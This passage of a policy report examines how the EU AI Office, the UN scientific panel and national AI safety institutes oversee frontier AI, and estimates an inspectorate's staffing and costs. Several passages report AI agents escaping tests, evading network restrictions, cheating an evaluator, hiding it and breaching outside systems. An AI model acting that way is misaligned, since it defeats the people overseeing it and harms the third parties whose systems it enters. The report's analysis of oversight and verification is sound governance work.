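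The panel cannot issue orders or fines, and most of its members have other jobs. It can advise the office on what to investigate, but it cannot replace evaluators who work on a model for weeks. It held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about models that had escaped their developers' control, models that are becoming harder to monitor, and AI that improves itself.

Individual members can do more, because the Commission can appoint them directly to carry out an evaluation without a new selection round. It can also choose outsiders through an open call or hire them under a contract. The Commission must consider any contract with an AI provider in the previous 12 months when judging an expert's independence, and the provider may object to the choice. This could be awkward, because many of the people with recent experience testing frontier models got it by working with the companies, as METR's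 staff did.

The European Commission says it has also invited bids from contractors for technical assistance on AI safety, including the evaluation of AI agents. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to help with model testing. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) adds that the office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This could be the small staff's most productive source of leads, since one employee's message might point to a violation that would take evaluators months to find.

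### The wait for Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, when governments wanted to know how dangerous Anthropic's Mythos model was, the office could not yet compel access to it. Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's technology department. But ENISA could test it only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, because the US government had tightly restricted the model's distribution abroad. UK AISI, by contrast, got access under a voluntary arrangement.

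Virkkunen told Parliament that from August providers would have to grant access where the office needed it. This solves only part of the problem, because Article 92 binds Anthropic but not the US government. If an American export order prohibited access that a European decision required, the company would have to break one of them, and an EU fine would penalize it for obeying its own government. The Commission could still keep the model off the European market, but that would have little effect if the company was not selling it there. An EU official told AFP that such a delay could happen again.

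### What the office has done since August

The office sent its first information requests within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had already received them.

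One set of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. A second, broader set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. Some developers received no request. Virkkunen said this was because the Commission had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

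Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's escapes. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), relaying Euronews' account, says that both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The Commission put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on Friday 6 November. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that it had asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

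Virkkunen said the companies had sent the Commission incident reports, but her staff lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report the AI Act requires, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The duty to report already applied in May, but the office could not yet enforce it.

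OpenAI and Anthropic replied to the latest questions on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

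By then, four months after the powers took effect, the Commission had announced no Article 92 evaluation, corrective order or fine. ENISA's test of Mythos came from Anthropic's offer and not from a formal decision, so it does not count as an Article 92 evaluation. Four months is too short to show that the office won't act. Christoph points out that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of starting to enforce its rules for large online platforms in 2023, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

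### Does the Act cover tests made before release?

Any case against OpenAI or Anthropic will have to deal with an apparent gap in the law. The incidents happened during testing, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that the exemption leaves Europeans unprotected from dangerous experiments.

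The Commission rejects that reading. It told Soares that a provider's duties for an advanced model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Act applies from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, for example through a cyberattack.

The Act's text supports both views. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, sale or use. That requirement would make little sense if the Act did not apply before release. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market. He told Soares there is no clear consensus on how the office's powers apply to a model still in testing.

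The Commission might be able to avoid the hardest version of the question by focusing its case on the company's precautions rather than the test itself. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also looks weaker when a company runs new tests on a model it already sells.

Even if the Commission wins the legal argument, its remedies fit these incidents poorly, because a company can't withdraw a model it has not released. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a provider can say it has fixed the fault, or has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which precautions they could demand, such as cutting models off from the internet until the company has solved the problem. The office would then need staff who could check that the models were cut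 off.

### Too small, or only four months old?

Regnier has called the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already made companies hand over information, though he declined to give details. There is a reasonable case for starting with questions and talks, which cost little and can fix a careless mistake sooner than a long legal case would. If Chayes and Chayes are right that most breaches come from unclear rules and lack of means, 40 people who know the companies well could prevent many of them. The prospect of an evaluation or a market ban may also make the companies more cooperative than they would be with a voluntary body.

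Critics reply that the office can't check what companies tell it. In November, Pour Demain and other organisations sent EU leaders an open letter backed by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. According to Uuk's summary, the organisations argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the means to verify claims about compute use and test results. Benifei and Pandit also want more technical staff. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the Commission president's party, has said that enforcement is not at the level he would like.

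The unreported RubyGems incident and Virkkunen's own remarks show that the office depends heavily on what companies choose to send it, as critics say. But better model evaluators would not necessarily have found the incident. To find it, the office would have had to demand the company's logs and search them.

The present staff are probably enough to compare dozens of replies, spot evasive answers and follow them up. With contractors and members of the Scientific Panel, they could probably evaluate one model in depth for one or two risks. They could not do this for every major release from every leading developer, let alone repeat the tests after each update. A company could therefore expect its declarations to go unchecked most of the time.

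A larger safety unit would give the Commission stronger evidence, but it would not remove the political obstacle to fining American companies. The official who spoke to AFP admitted that the EU might hesitate to use its full powers against them because Europe depends so much on US technology. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could raise tensions further.

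## What can the UN panel and the national AI institutes check?

The AI Office can order a company to hand over a model, but it has few people to test one. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 specialists but no right to see a model, a log or a data centre. Britain's AISI employs skilled testers, but companies decide whether to give them unreleased models.

### A panel that reviews other people's evidence

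Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel assesses AI's opportunities, risks and impacts by "synthesizing and analysing existing research". It writes one report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. It can set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. The resolution does not give it the power to demand documents, question a company's staff or test a model.

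The panel is also not allowed to deal with military AI, so its first report left out military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies. The panel cannot reassure rival states about each other's military systems, even though that may be the reassurance they want most.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025 and appointed the panel's members to three-year terms in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each. Members serve in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people who work for AI companies. According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the 40 members come from academia, industry, civil society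 and the technical community.

The first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names 21 people in the secretariat, none of whom has the job of testing models. Nine are rapporteurs from other UN bodies, such as the cultural agency UNESCO and the human rights office. Three people at the United Nations University help with editing and drafting. The rest coordinate, raise funds, arrange logistics or handle communications.

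The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, gave money or help in kind, and the secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without this support. WHO also depended on voluntary funding before the Ebola epidemic, though the panel costs far less to run. The Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms in the session that begins in September 2027, before the current members' appointments end.

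The members wrote the report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. They found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and that most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. They also counted over 40 types of AI governance instrument, from binding laws to company pledges, and found that these rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

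Maria Ressa, a co-chair from the Philippines, said the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). Governments will find it harder to dismiss a conclusion that specialists from 37 countries accept. But the rule makes the panel slow to warn about a new danger when the evidence is thin and experts disagree. The panel's report describes this dilemma for policymakers, since it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is good.

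### What the panel said about the Hugging Face breach

The report came out on 1 July, before anyone had disclosed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covered the case on 21 September in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief's summary says that between May and July the agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of both companies' systems, and no human directed the individual steps.

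The panel drew on disclosures by the two companies, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. It did not examine the agents or the logs itself, so it could explain what the known facts implied but not discover facts that the companies and METR had missed or left out.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson of the case was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that today's training may produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, break safety rules they understand and hide what they have done. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or how soon one might happen. It reviewed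 practices in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object to the panel's emphasis on the model. They argue that the system did not malfunction, and that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of the company giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing its rules weakly. They think the panel's brief treats the agents' written reasoning too much like the thoughts of a human mind and pays too little attention to the company's legal liability. The panel had raised liability, but noted that it is difficult to prove causation and define reasonable care.

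The panel did blame several layers of protection. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a passage from the brief that lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. Poor security and the model's own bad behavior could both have contributed. To judge how much each did, an investigator would want to rerun the agents with the legitimate routes restored and see whether they still cheated. The investigator would also want internal messages showing what OpenAI's staff knew and when, but the panel has no right to rerun the agents or obtain the messages.

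### Two days of discussion a year

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others discuss AI for up to two days a year. Its joint secretariat is drawn from the Secretary-General's office, the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office (United Nations, 2026). The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the next will be in New York in May 2027.

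The Dialogue's two co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary, which no government has to accept. The second Dialogue could go slightly further, because its co-chairs will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Such an understanding could help negotiators define an incident or a common test, but the resolution gives the Dialogue no power to impose a rule, order an inspection or penalise anyone.

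Before then, on 15 December 2026, the General Assembly is due to hold an informal meeting on responsible AI. According to Biometric Update, the meeting is meant to build political support for the 2027 Dialogue.

### How the national institutes test together

Government testers from several countries already work together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. Members mainly try to agree on how to measure what AI systems do.

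The network's first three joint exercises mostly examined the tests themselves.

| Exercise | Models | What the testers examined |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models | Safeguards in ten languages, against five kinds of harmful request |
| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models, acting as agents | Leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks |

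Testers from Britain, Singapore and the United States carried out the first exercise and found that small differences in method, and in how a team had optimised the model to run, could change the results. If two teams reported different scores for the same model, an international body would have to find out whether they disagreed about the model or had unknowingly run different tests.

Singapore's institute led the second exercise. Participants translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Both people and an AI model judged the answers. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied by language. The participants concluded that testers need translations that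 fit the local culture and clearer instructions for the people who judge the answers.

In the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain the work on cyberattacks. The participants said they were more interested in problems of method than in the models' scores, because tests of agents were still at an early stage. The published accounts of the second and third exercises list participants from nine of the ten founding members, all except the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

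Joint tests can catch errors that one institute would miss. If two institutes each have a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability in a model and they work independently, at least one will find it 84% of the time. If the second institute copies the first one's software and instructions, the chance may stay close to 60%. The network's members therefore need to agree on what to report and how to score it, but let each team try its own methods of drawing out a model's abilities.

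None of these exercises checked whether a company had kept a promise. The network has no inspectors of its own and no right to obtain a model. Each institute sends its own employees, who answer to their own government. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI listed the network among several useful forums that are each "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and suggested the UN as one possible place for more continuous discussion.

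### Large and small institutes

AISI is by far the largest of the institutes for which figures are available. In August 2025 it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, though both numbers may have changed since. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), receives $10 million a year. According to the Associated Press, that is about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would put AISI's at roughly $80 million.

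The smaller institutes have far less money and staff. When Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in 2024, it promised C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. Global News (2026) reports that the Canadian government added $2 million for cybersecurity research on 3 December 2026, days after an apparent attack on an online export-control system affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 with plans for about 30 staff. Even if all of them were technical, it would have only a third as many technical staff as AISI had in 2025.

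These differences limit which tests an institute can attempt. A team of 30 that tried to build a cyber range like AISI's Zero Energy might have few people left to work on biological risks, manipulation or agents that escape their tests. It could still run tests that others designed, or specialise in one subject, as Singapore did with languages.

Staff and budgets are an incomplete measure, however. The panel warns that the usual measures of a country's AI capacity count investments, training programmes and institutions, but do not show whether the country has the human skills and surrounding conditions to use them. CAISI can also call on other parts of the US government, including agencies with classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. The events of September 2026 also showed that the institute with the most money does not always get access to the model.

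### How AISI lost access to new models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners on 1 September 2026, without first letting AISI test it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release, and that similar American bodies got access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to Anthropic. British officials quoted by the Financial Times saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among US technology companies.

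Three weeks later, the problem appeared to affect OpenAI too. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Its sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

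That last claim is hard to assess. De Zoete also wrote in the letter that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra first and the White House then allowed OpenAI to share it. Or the official may have described a new policy as an old one. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro when it published its report.

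On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying, according to a Bloomberg account carried by NDTV Profit. Narayan said a summit with King Charles III had helped ministers and technology executives to talk.

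Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest generation of models, but that a country that relies on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by the beginning of December, so OpenAI was still cooperating with it. The White House request and the terms of the reversal do not appear to be public. It is not known whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or whether the United States would let companies share unreleased models with institutes in other countries.

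### Skill without a right of access

AISI lost access because its arrangements with companies are voluntary and the companies' home government could ask them to stop. Its skills had not declined between August and September.

Suppose a skilled institute recognises 90% of the dangerous models it tests, but gets access to only half of all new models. If the missing half is random, it will catch 45% of the dangerous models. A less skilled institute with a guaranteed right to test every model would catch as many if it recognised only 45% of the dangerous ones. In practice, the missing models may not be random. Mythos 5.1 went only to approved partners because of security and safety concerns, so the skilled institute may be most likely to miss the models that most need testing. It would then catch fewer than 45% of the dangerous ones.

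The opposite argument is that voluntary access brings benefits that a legal right might not. Companies can share unreleased models early and in confidence, and their engineers may help testers get good results. If Britain threatened companies with penalties, they might have lawyers deal with the testers instead. AISI built its expertise under voluntary arrangements, while the AI Office had not announced any formal model evaluations four months after gaining its powers. However, a company's willingness to cooperate is of little use if its government objects.

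A British law could require access to any model on sale in Britain, but it could conflict with American export orders, a problem the AI Office may also face. Only an agreement with the US government could make access dependable, and it would need terms that no single official could change within weeks.

### States that have no institute

Most governments cannot test a frontier model. Accascina asks why the other 191 states should not have the assurance that British and American testers provide. He compares these states to countries that have no nuclear industry but still benefit from the IAEA's inspections. He also argues that AI companies would gain, since one multilateral evaluation could reassure many markets and spare the companies a separate deal with each country.

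The comparison with the IAEA holds only in part. IAEA member states receive the agency's findings and have a say in how it works. A foreign government reading an AISI report has no say in which model AISI tests, what it looks for or what it leaves out. It also has to trust that Britain has not softened a result to protect its relations with Washington or with a company.

Published results can still be useful to it, especially for dangers that do not depend on where the model is used. If AISI finds that a model can break into a well-defended network, that matters as much to a power company in Nairobi as to one in London. Both can improve their defences without repeating the test. But results published after a model's release give no advance warning, and AISI may have to keep earlier results confidential. Britain might also hesitate to pass on details that the US government wanted to protect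 if AISI could lose its own access as a result.

Results transfer much less well where language and local conditions matter. The panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" in that language, and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A clinic in Tigray could learn very little from a good result in English. The panel argues that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, but nobody in London or Washington can do that for every country.

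A small state could do some of this work itself. Testers need the public version of a model, fluent speakers of the local language, and people who know how a clinic or tax office would use the model. All of this costs much less than a cyber range. They don't need the weights or an unreleased model. Kenya took part in the second joint exercise, which included Kiswahili. Larger institutes could test for dangerous abilities and publish what they find, while smaller ones check how released models behave in their own languages and services.

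For that division of labour to work, governments would have to accept one another's evaluations. Biometric Update describes this mutual recognition as an unsettled question in the plans for a UN convention on AI. A government would at least need to know which version the testers had, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts the testers allowed and how they scored cheating. It would also want some way to confirm that the version on sale was the one tested.

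States without an institute can also contribute evidence. The panel points out that AI failures can cross borders, and no organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern. A government does not need a frontier laboratory to notice that an agent has entered one of its databases, as Australia's government did. If many governments recorded such events in the same format, analysts could look for patterns that no company had reported.

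## How many people would an AI inspectorate need?

No AI body inspects data centres in several countries, so there is no existing headcount to use as a guide. An estimate has to start from how many sites and models the inspectorate checks, how often it checks them, and how long each check takes. If the inspectorate enforces a limit on compute, the time per check depends on which methods are ready to use.

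### Counting chips on site

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart write that they think inspectors could start physical checks immediately if states let them in. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and set up cameras to check that declared chips stay in place. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory onwards than rely on finding secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a developer may be able to spread one training run across many sites.

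Inspectors would not have to open every machine. Take a site with 50,000 chips in 6,250 servers, and assume the operator has misdescribed the contents of 1% of them. If inspectors check n servers at random, their chance of reaching at least one false entry is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which comes to 95% when n is about 300. At five minutes a server, two inspectors working together would spend 25 hours on this. A team of four could do it in about a day and a half and use the rest of a three-day visit for records, cameras and interviews. Five minutes is optimistic if the operator has to shut each machine down first.

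Counting chips shows how much computing an operator could do, but not what the chips are doing. The operator could keep a register of jobs, and inspectors could rerun some of them to check whether the results match. The reruns would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer users' questions send out very little. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips and only slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve customers but would be nearly useless for a large training run. This needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would not have to read the operator's code, but they would have to check the cabling and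 keep watching it.

Scher and Thiergart conclude from cases like this that greater physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Most of the methods they review need years of research, so an early agreement would depend heavily on visits. States would have to admit more foreign inspectors to sensitive buildings, and the inspectorate would have to employ them.

### Seals, cameras and records

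Once inspectors have counted something, a seal or camera can save them from counting it again. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency's cameras, electronic seals and other field systems fail less than once in a thousand uses. Inspectors can check a new type of seal on the spot, whereas the old type had to go back to headquarters. At seven Canadian facilities, image-recognition software has substantially cut the time inspectors spend reviewing footage.

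An AI inspectorate could buy similar equipment now, but data centres would probably be harder to seal than stores of spent fuel. Technicians replace faulty parts all the time, and someone would have to account for every broken seal.

An inspectorate could monitor data centres by satellite with only a few analysts and without the state's permission. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) say in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that commercial images can show details smaller than a metre, including specialised cooling units, and that infrared sensors can detect a data centre's heat. A state could try to hide a data centre by building it underground, pumping its heat into a lake, or putting it inside a power plant.

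Inspectors can also use electricity use to make a rough estimate of computation. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that power data alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often such a method would raise a false alarm. Small runs would also be hard to spot. Training BLOOM, an earlier language model, drew an average of only about 150 kilowatts.

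Analysts can use records of chip sales to decide where to look. If a region imports far more advanced chips than its declared data centres need, the inspectorate has a reason to ask questions. Customs and financial records already exist, though Wasil and colleagues note that a buyer can use shell companies or older chips, and a state can make its own chips.

Cloud companies also record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today. However, each company's records cover only its own service, and a customer can split a job between providers. The records also leave out companies that train models in their own data centres.

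Software can sort these records, but people have to deal with its mistakes. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. If 200 data centres each ran 1,000 jobs a month, the software misjudged 5% of those jobs, and each mistake took an hour to resolve, the mistakes would take 120,000 hours a year, or full-time work for 75 analysts.

### Chips that report on themselves

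Servers around the world could establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip's reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer from the chip's supposed location, so Scher and Thiergart say this method probably needs better chip security.

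Chips could also report how much computing they do. Ansari describes three designs:

- Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters that track its operations. They would be the cheapest to adapt, but engineers built them for debugging, and an operator could reach them through the chip's own software.
- A chip could contain thousands of tiny security blocks that permit only a licensed amount of computing. With 10,000 blocks they would take up less than 1% of an H100, but they would lie exposed across its surface.
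- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case could watch everything that enters or leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Ansari cites an estimate that such metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to reach enough chips. If work began in 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and 2035. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years and fit it to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for new ones. Ansari's review found no working prototypes of on-chip metering, so the longer estimate looks safer for planning.

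Ansari examined 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. He also warns that they will become harder to introduce as more countries learn to make advanced chips. He thinks tampering with the hardware should leave evidence, but the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Even with the best chips, inspectors would still need to visit and look for that evidence.

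### What existing inspectorates do

In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, under agreements with 190 states. Its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, according to NEI Magazine. The agency has had about 280 inspectors in recent years, so each spent about 50 days there on average. The average activity took 4.7 inspector-days.

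The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) provides €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026. The agency listed another €51 million of verification work and equipment that its regular budget did not cover. Including €1 million of regular funding for capital investment, the total would be €223.7 million. The secretariat had asked for an increase in line with inflation, but member states froze the agency's whole budget in cash terms. According to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), the regular budget pays for inspections, while new tools and methods depend heavily on voluntary contributions.

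The OPCW is smaller, with roughly 500 staff, of whom perhaps 100 to 150 are inspectors, and a budget of about €80 million. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, it inspected about 240 industrial sites a year. Its inspectors also monitored the destruction of chemical weapons until 2023, when the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile.

Both organisations rely mainly on visits. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty shows what continuous presence requires. It let the United States keep up to 30 inspectors at a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and gave the Soviet Union the same right at a plant in Utah. Because Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, the Americans watched the exits day and night and checked any vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile. Inspections under the treaty ended in 2001, but American monitors stayed at Votkinsk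 until December 2009 under another arms treaty, START I.

A team of 30 inspectors can staff about five posts around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours, and an employee who works 200 eight-hour days covers 1,600 of them, so each post needs five or six people. Putting 30 inspectors at each of 200 data centres would take 6,000 people, more than 20 times as many inspectors as the IAEA has. An AI inspectorate could keep inspectors continuously at only a handful of the largest sites, and would have to rely on visits and equipment at the rest.

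### A worked example

Every input in this example is an assumption, chosen to show the method. The inspectorate covers 200 data centres. Four inspectors visit each one four times a year and stay for three days:

200 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 9,600 person-days.

If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, the job takes 96 inspectors. Analysis, training and logistics double that to 192 staff, or about 200.

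The inspectorate also evaluates 30 models a year. Each evaluation takes ten people 20 working days:

30 × 10 × 20 = 6,000 person-days.

At 200 working days a year, this is full-time work for 30 people. The estimate covers setting up the model, drawing out its abilities and reviewing the results, but not building new tests. AISI's hardest cyber range took five months to build. If ten people spent that long on one test, it would take just over four person-years of work, and building five such tests a year would occupy about 20 people.

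The total is 242 staff, close to the roughly 250 planned for the biological weapons inspectorate that governments abandoned in 2001, and to the number who worked at AISI in August 2025.

The assumption of 100 field days is probably generous, since it is twice the IAEA's average. At 50 days, the same visits would need 192 inspectors. Doubling that again for support staff would give 384. This might count some work twice, because inspectors who spend less time in the field can do more of the analysis themselves.

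### Which assumption matters most?

With the original assumptions, the total is

staff = 0.24 × sites × visits per site + evaluations + 20.

Each extra visit takes 12 person-days in the field and adds 0.24 of a post after doubling for support. Each extra evaluation takes 200 person-days and adds one post. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Staff for site inspections | Staff for evaluations and new tests | Total |
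|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 50 | 242 |
| 50 sites | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| 2,000 sites | 1,920 | 50 | 1,970 |
| One visit a year | 48 | 50 | 98 |
| Twelve visits a year | 576 | 50 | 626 |
| 10 evaluations a year | 192 | 30 | 222 |
| 100 evaluations a year | 192 | 120 | 312 |
| 50 field days per inspector | 384 | 50 | 434 |

The number of sites affects staffing most, because it could vary so widely. It depends on how small a data centre has to be before inspectors can ignore it. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large training run, so a state that wanted to cheat could avoid large sites. If the world had 10 million relevant chips, they would fill 200 sites of 50,000 chips or 2,000 sites of 5,000.

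Smaller sites should take less time to inspect, so the figure of 1,970 staff is too high. If two inspectors could check a small site in one day, four visits a year to 2,000 sites would take 16,000 person-days. That would require 160 inspectors, or 320 staff including support. Governments could also reduce the number of sites by agreeing to concentrate their chips in fewer places.

The right number of visits depends on how quickly someone could break the rule. A 100-day training run would overlap with at least one of four evenly spaced visits a year, but a 30-day run could start and finish between them. Monthly visits would catch more of these shorter runs but would require 384 more staff. Reliable cameras and network monitors might detect them with far fewer people.

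Inspectors also do not need to visit every site equally often. The IAEA works out how quickly each state could obtain material for a weapon and concentrates on the fastest routes. An AI inspectorate could visit the 50 largest data centres every month and the other 150 once a year. That would take 750 visits a year, slightly fewer than the 800 in the example.

The pace of model releases has a smaller effect on total staffing, but the evaluation posts may be the hardest to fill. The number of evaluations could also multiply if the agreement required a new one after each important update. If the agreement only required testing before release, inspectors would not need to visit data centres, and the inspectorate's size would depend almost entirely on the number of models.

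### What would it cost?

The costs below are also assumptions. Salaries include benefits, and the average covers everyone from drivers to senior researchers.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 240 people at €200,000 | €48 million |
| Travel | 800 visits by four people, at €3,000 each | €10 million |
| Cameras, seals and monitors | €100,000 per site | €20 million |
| Computing power for evaluations | €1 million per model | €30 million |
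| Secure offices and laboratories | Rent, guards and protected networks | €15 million |
| Total | | €123 million |

The computing figure allows for thousands of long test runs per model. The median run on AISI's hardest range cost $168, so 5,000 runs at that price would cost $840,000. The computing figure also assumes that developers supply the models at ordinary prices and that the inspectorate does not build a large data centre.

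The IAEA's spending provides a rough check. Its 2026 verification budget, divided by the field days its inspectors worked in 2023, comes to about €12,200 a day. At that rate, 9,600 days would cost €118 million. Staff and computing for the evaluations would add €40 million, for a total of nearly €160 million. The IAEA's figure includes the cost of laboratories that analyse nuclear samples, which an AI body would not need, but also overheads that the table may underestimate.

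A budget of €120 million to €160 million would be similar to the test-ban organisation's and well above the OPCW's. It would be roughly one and a half to two times AISI's budget, but less than the IAEA spends on verification. Governments already fund several bodies of this size, so cost alone would not make an AI inspectorate unrealistic.

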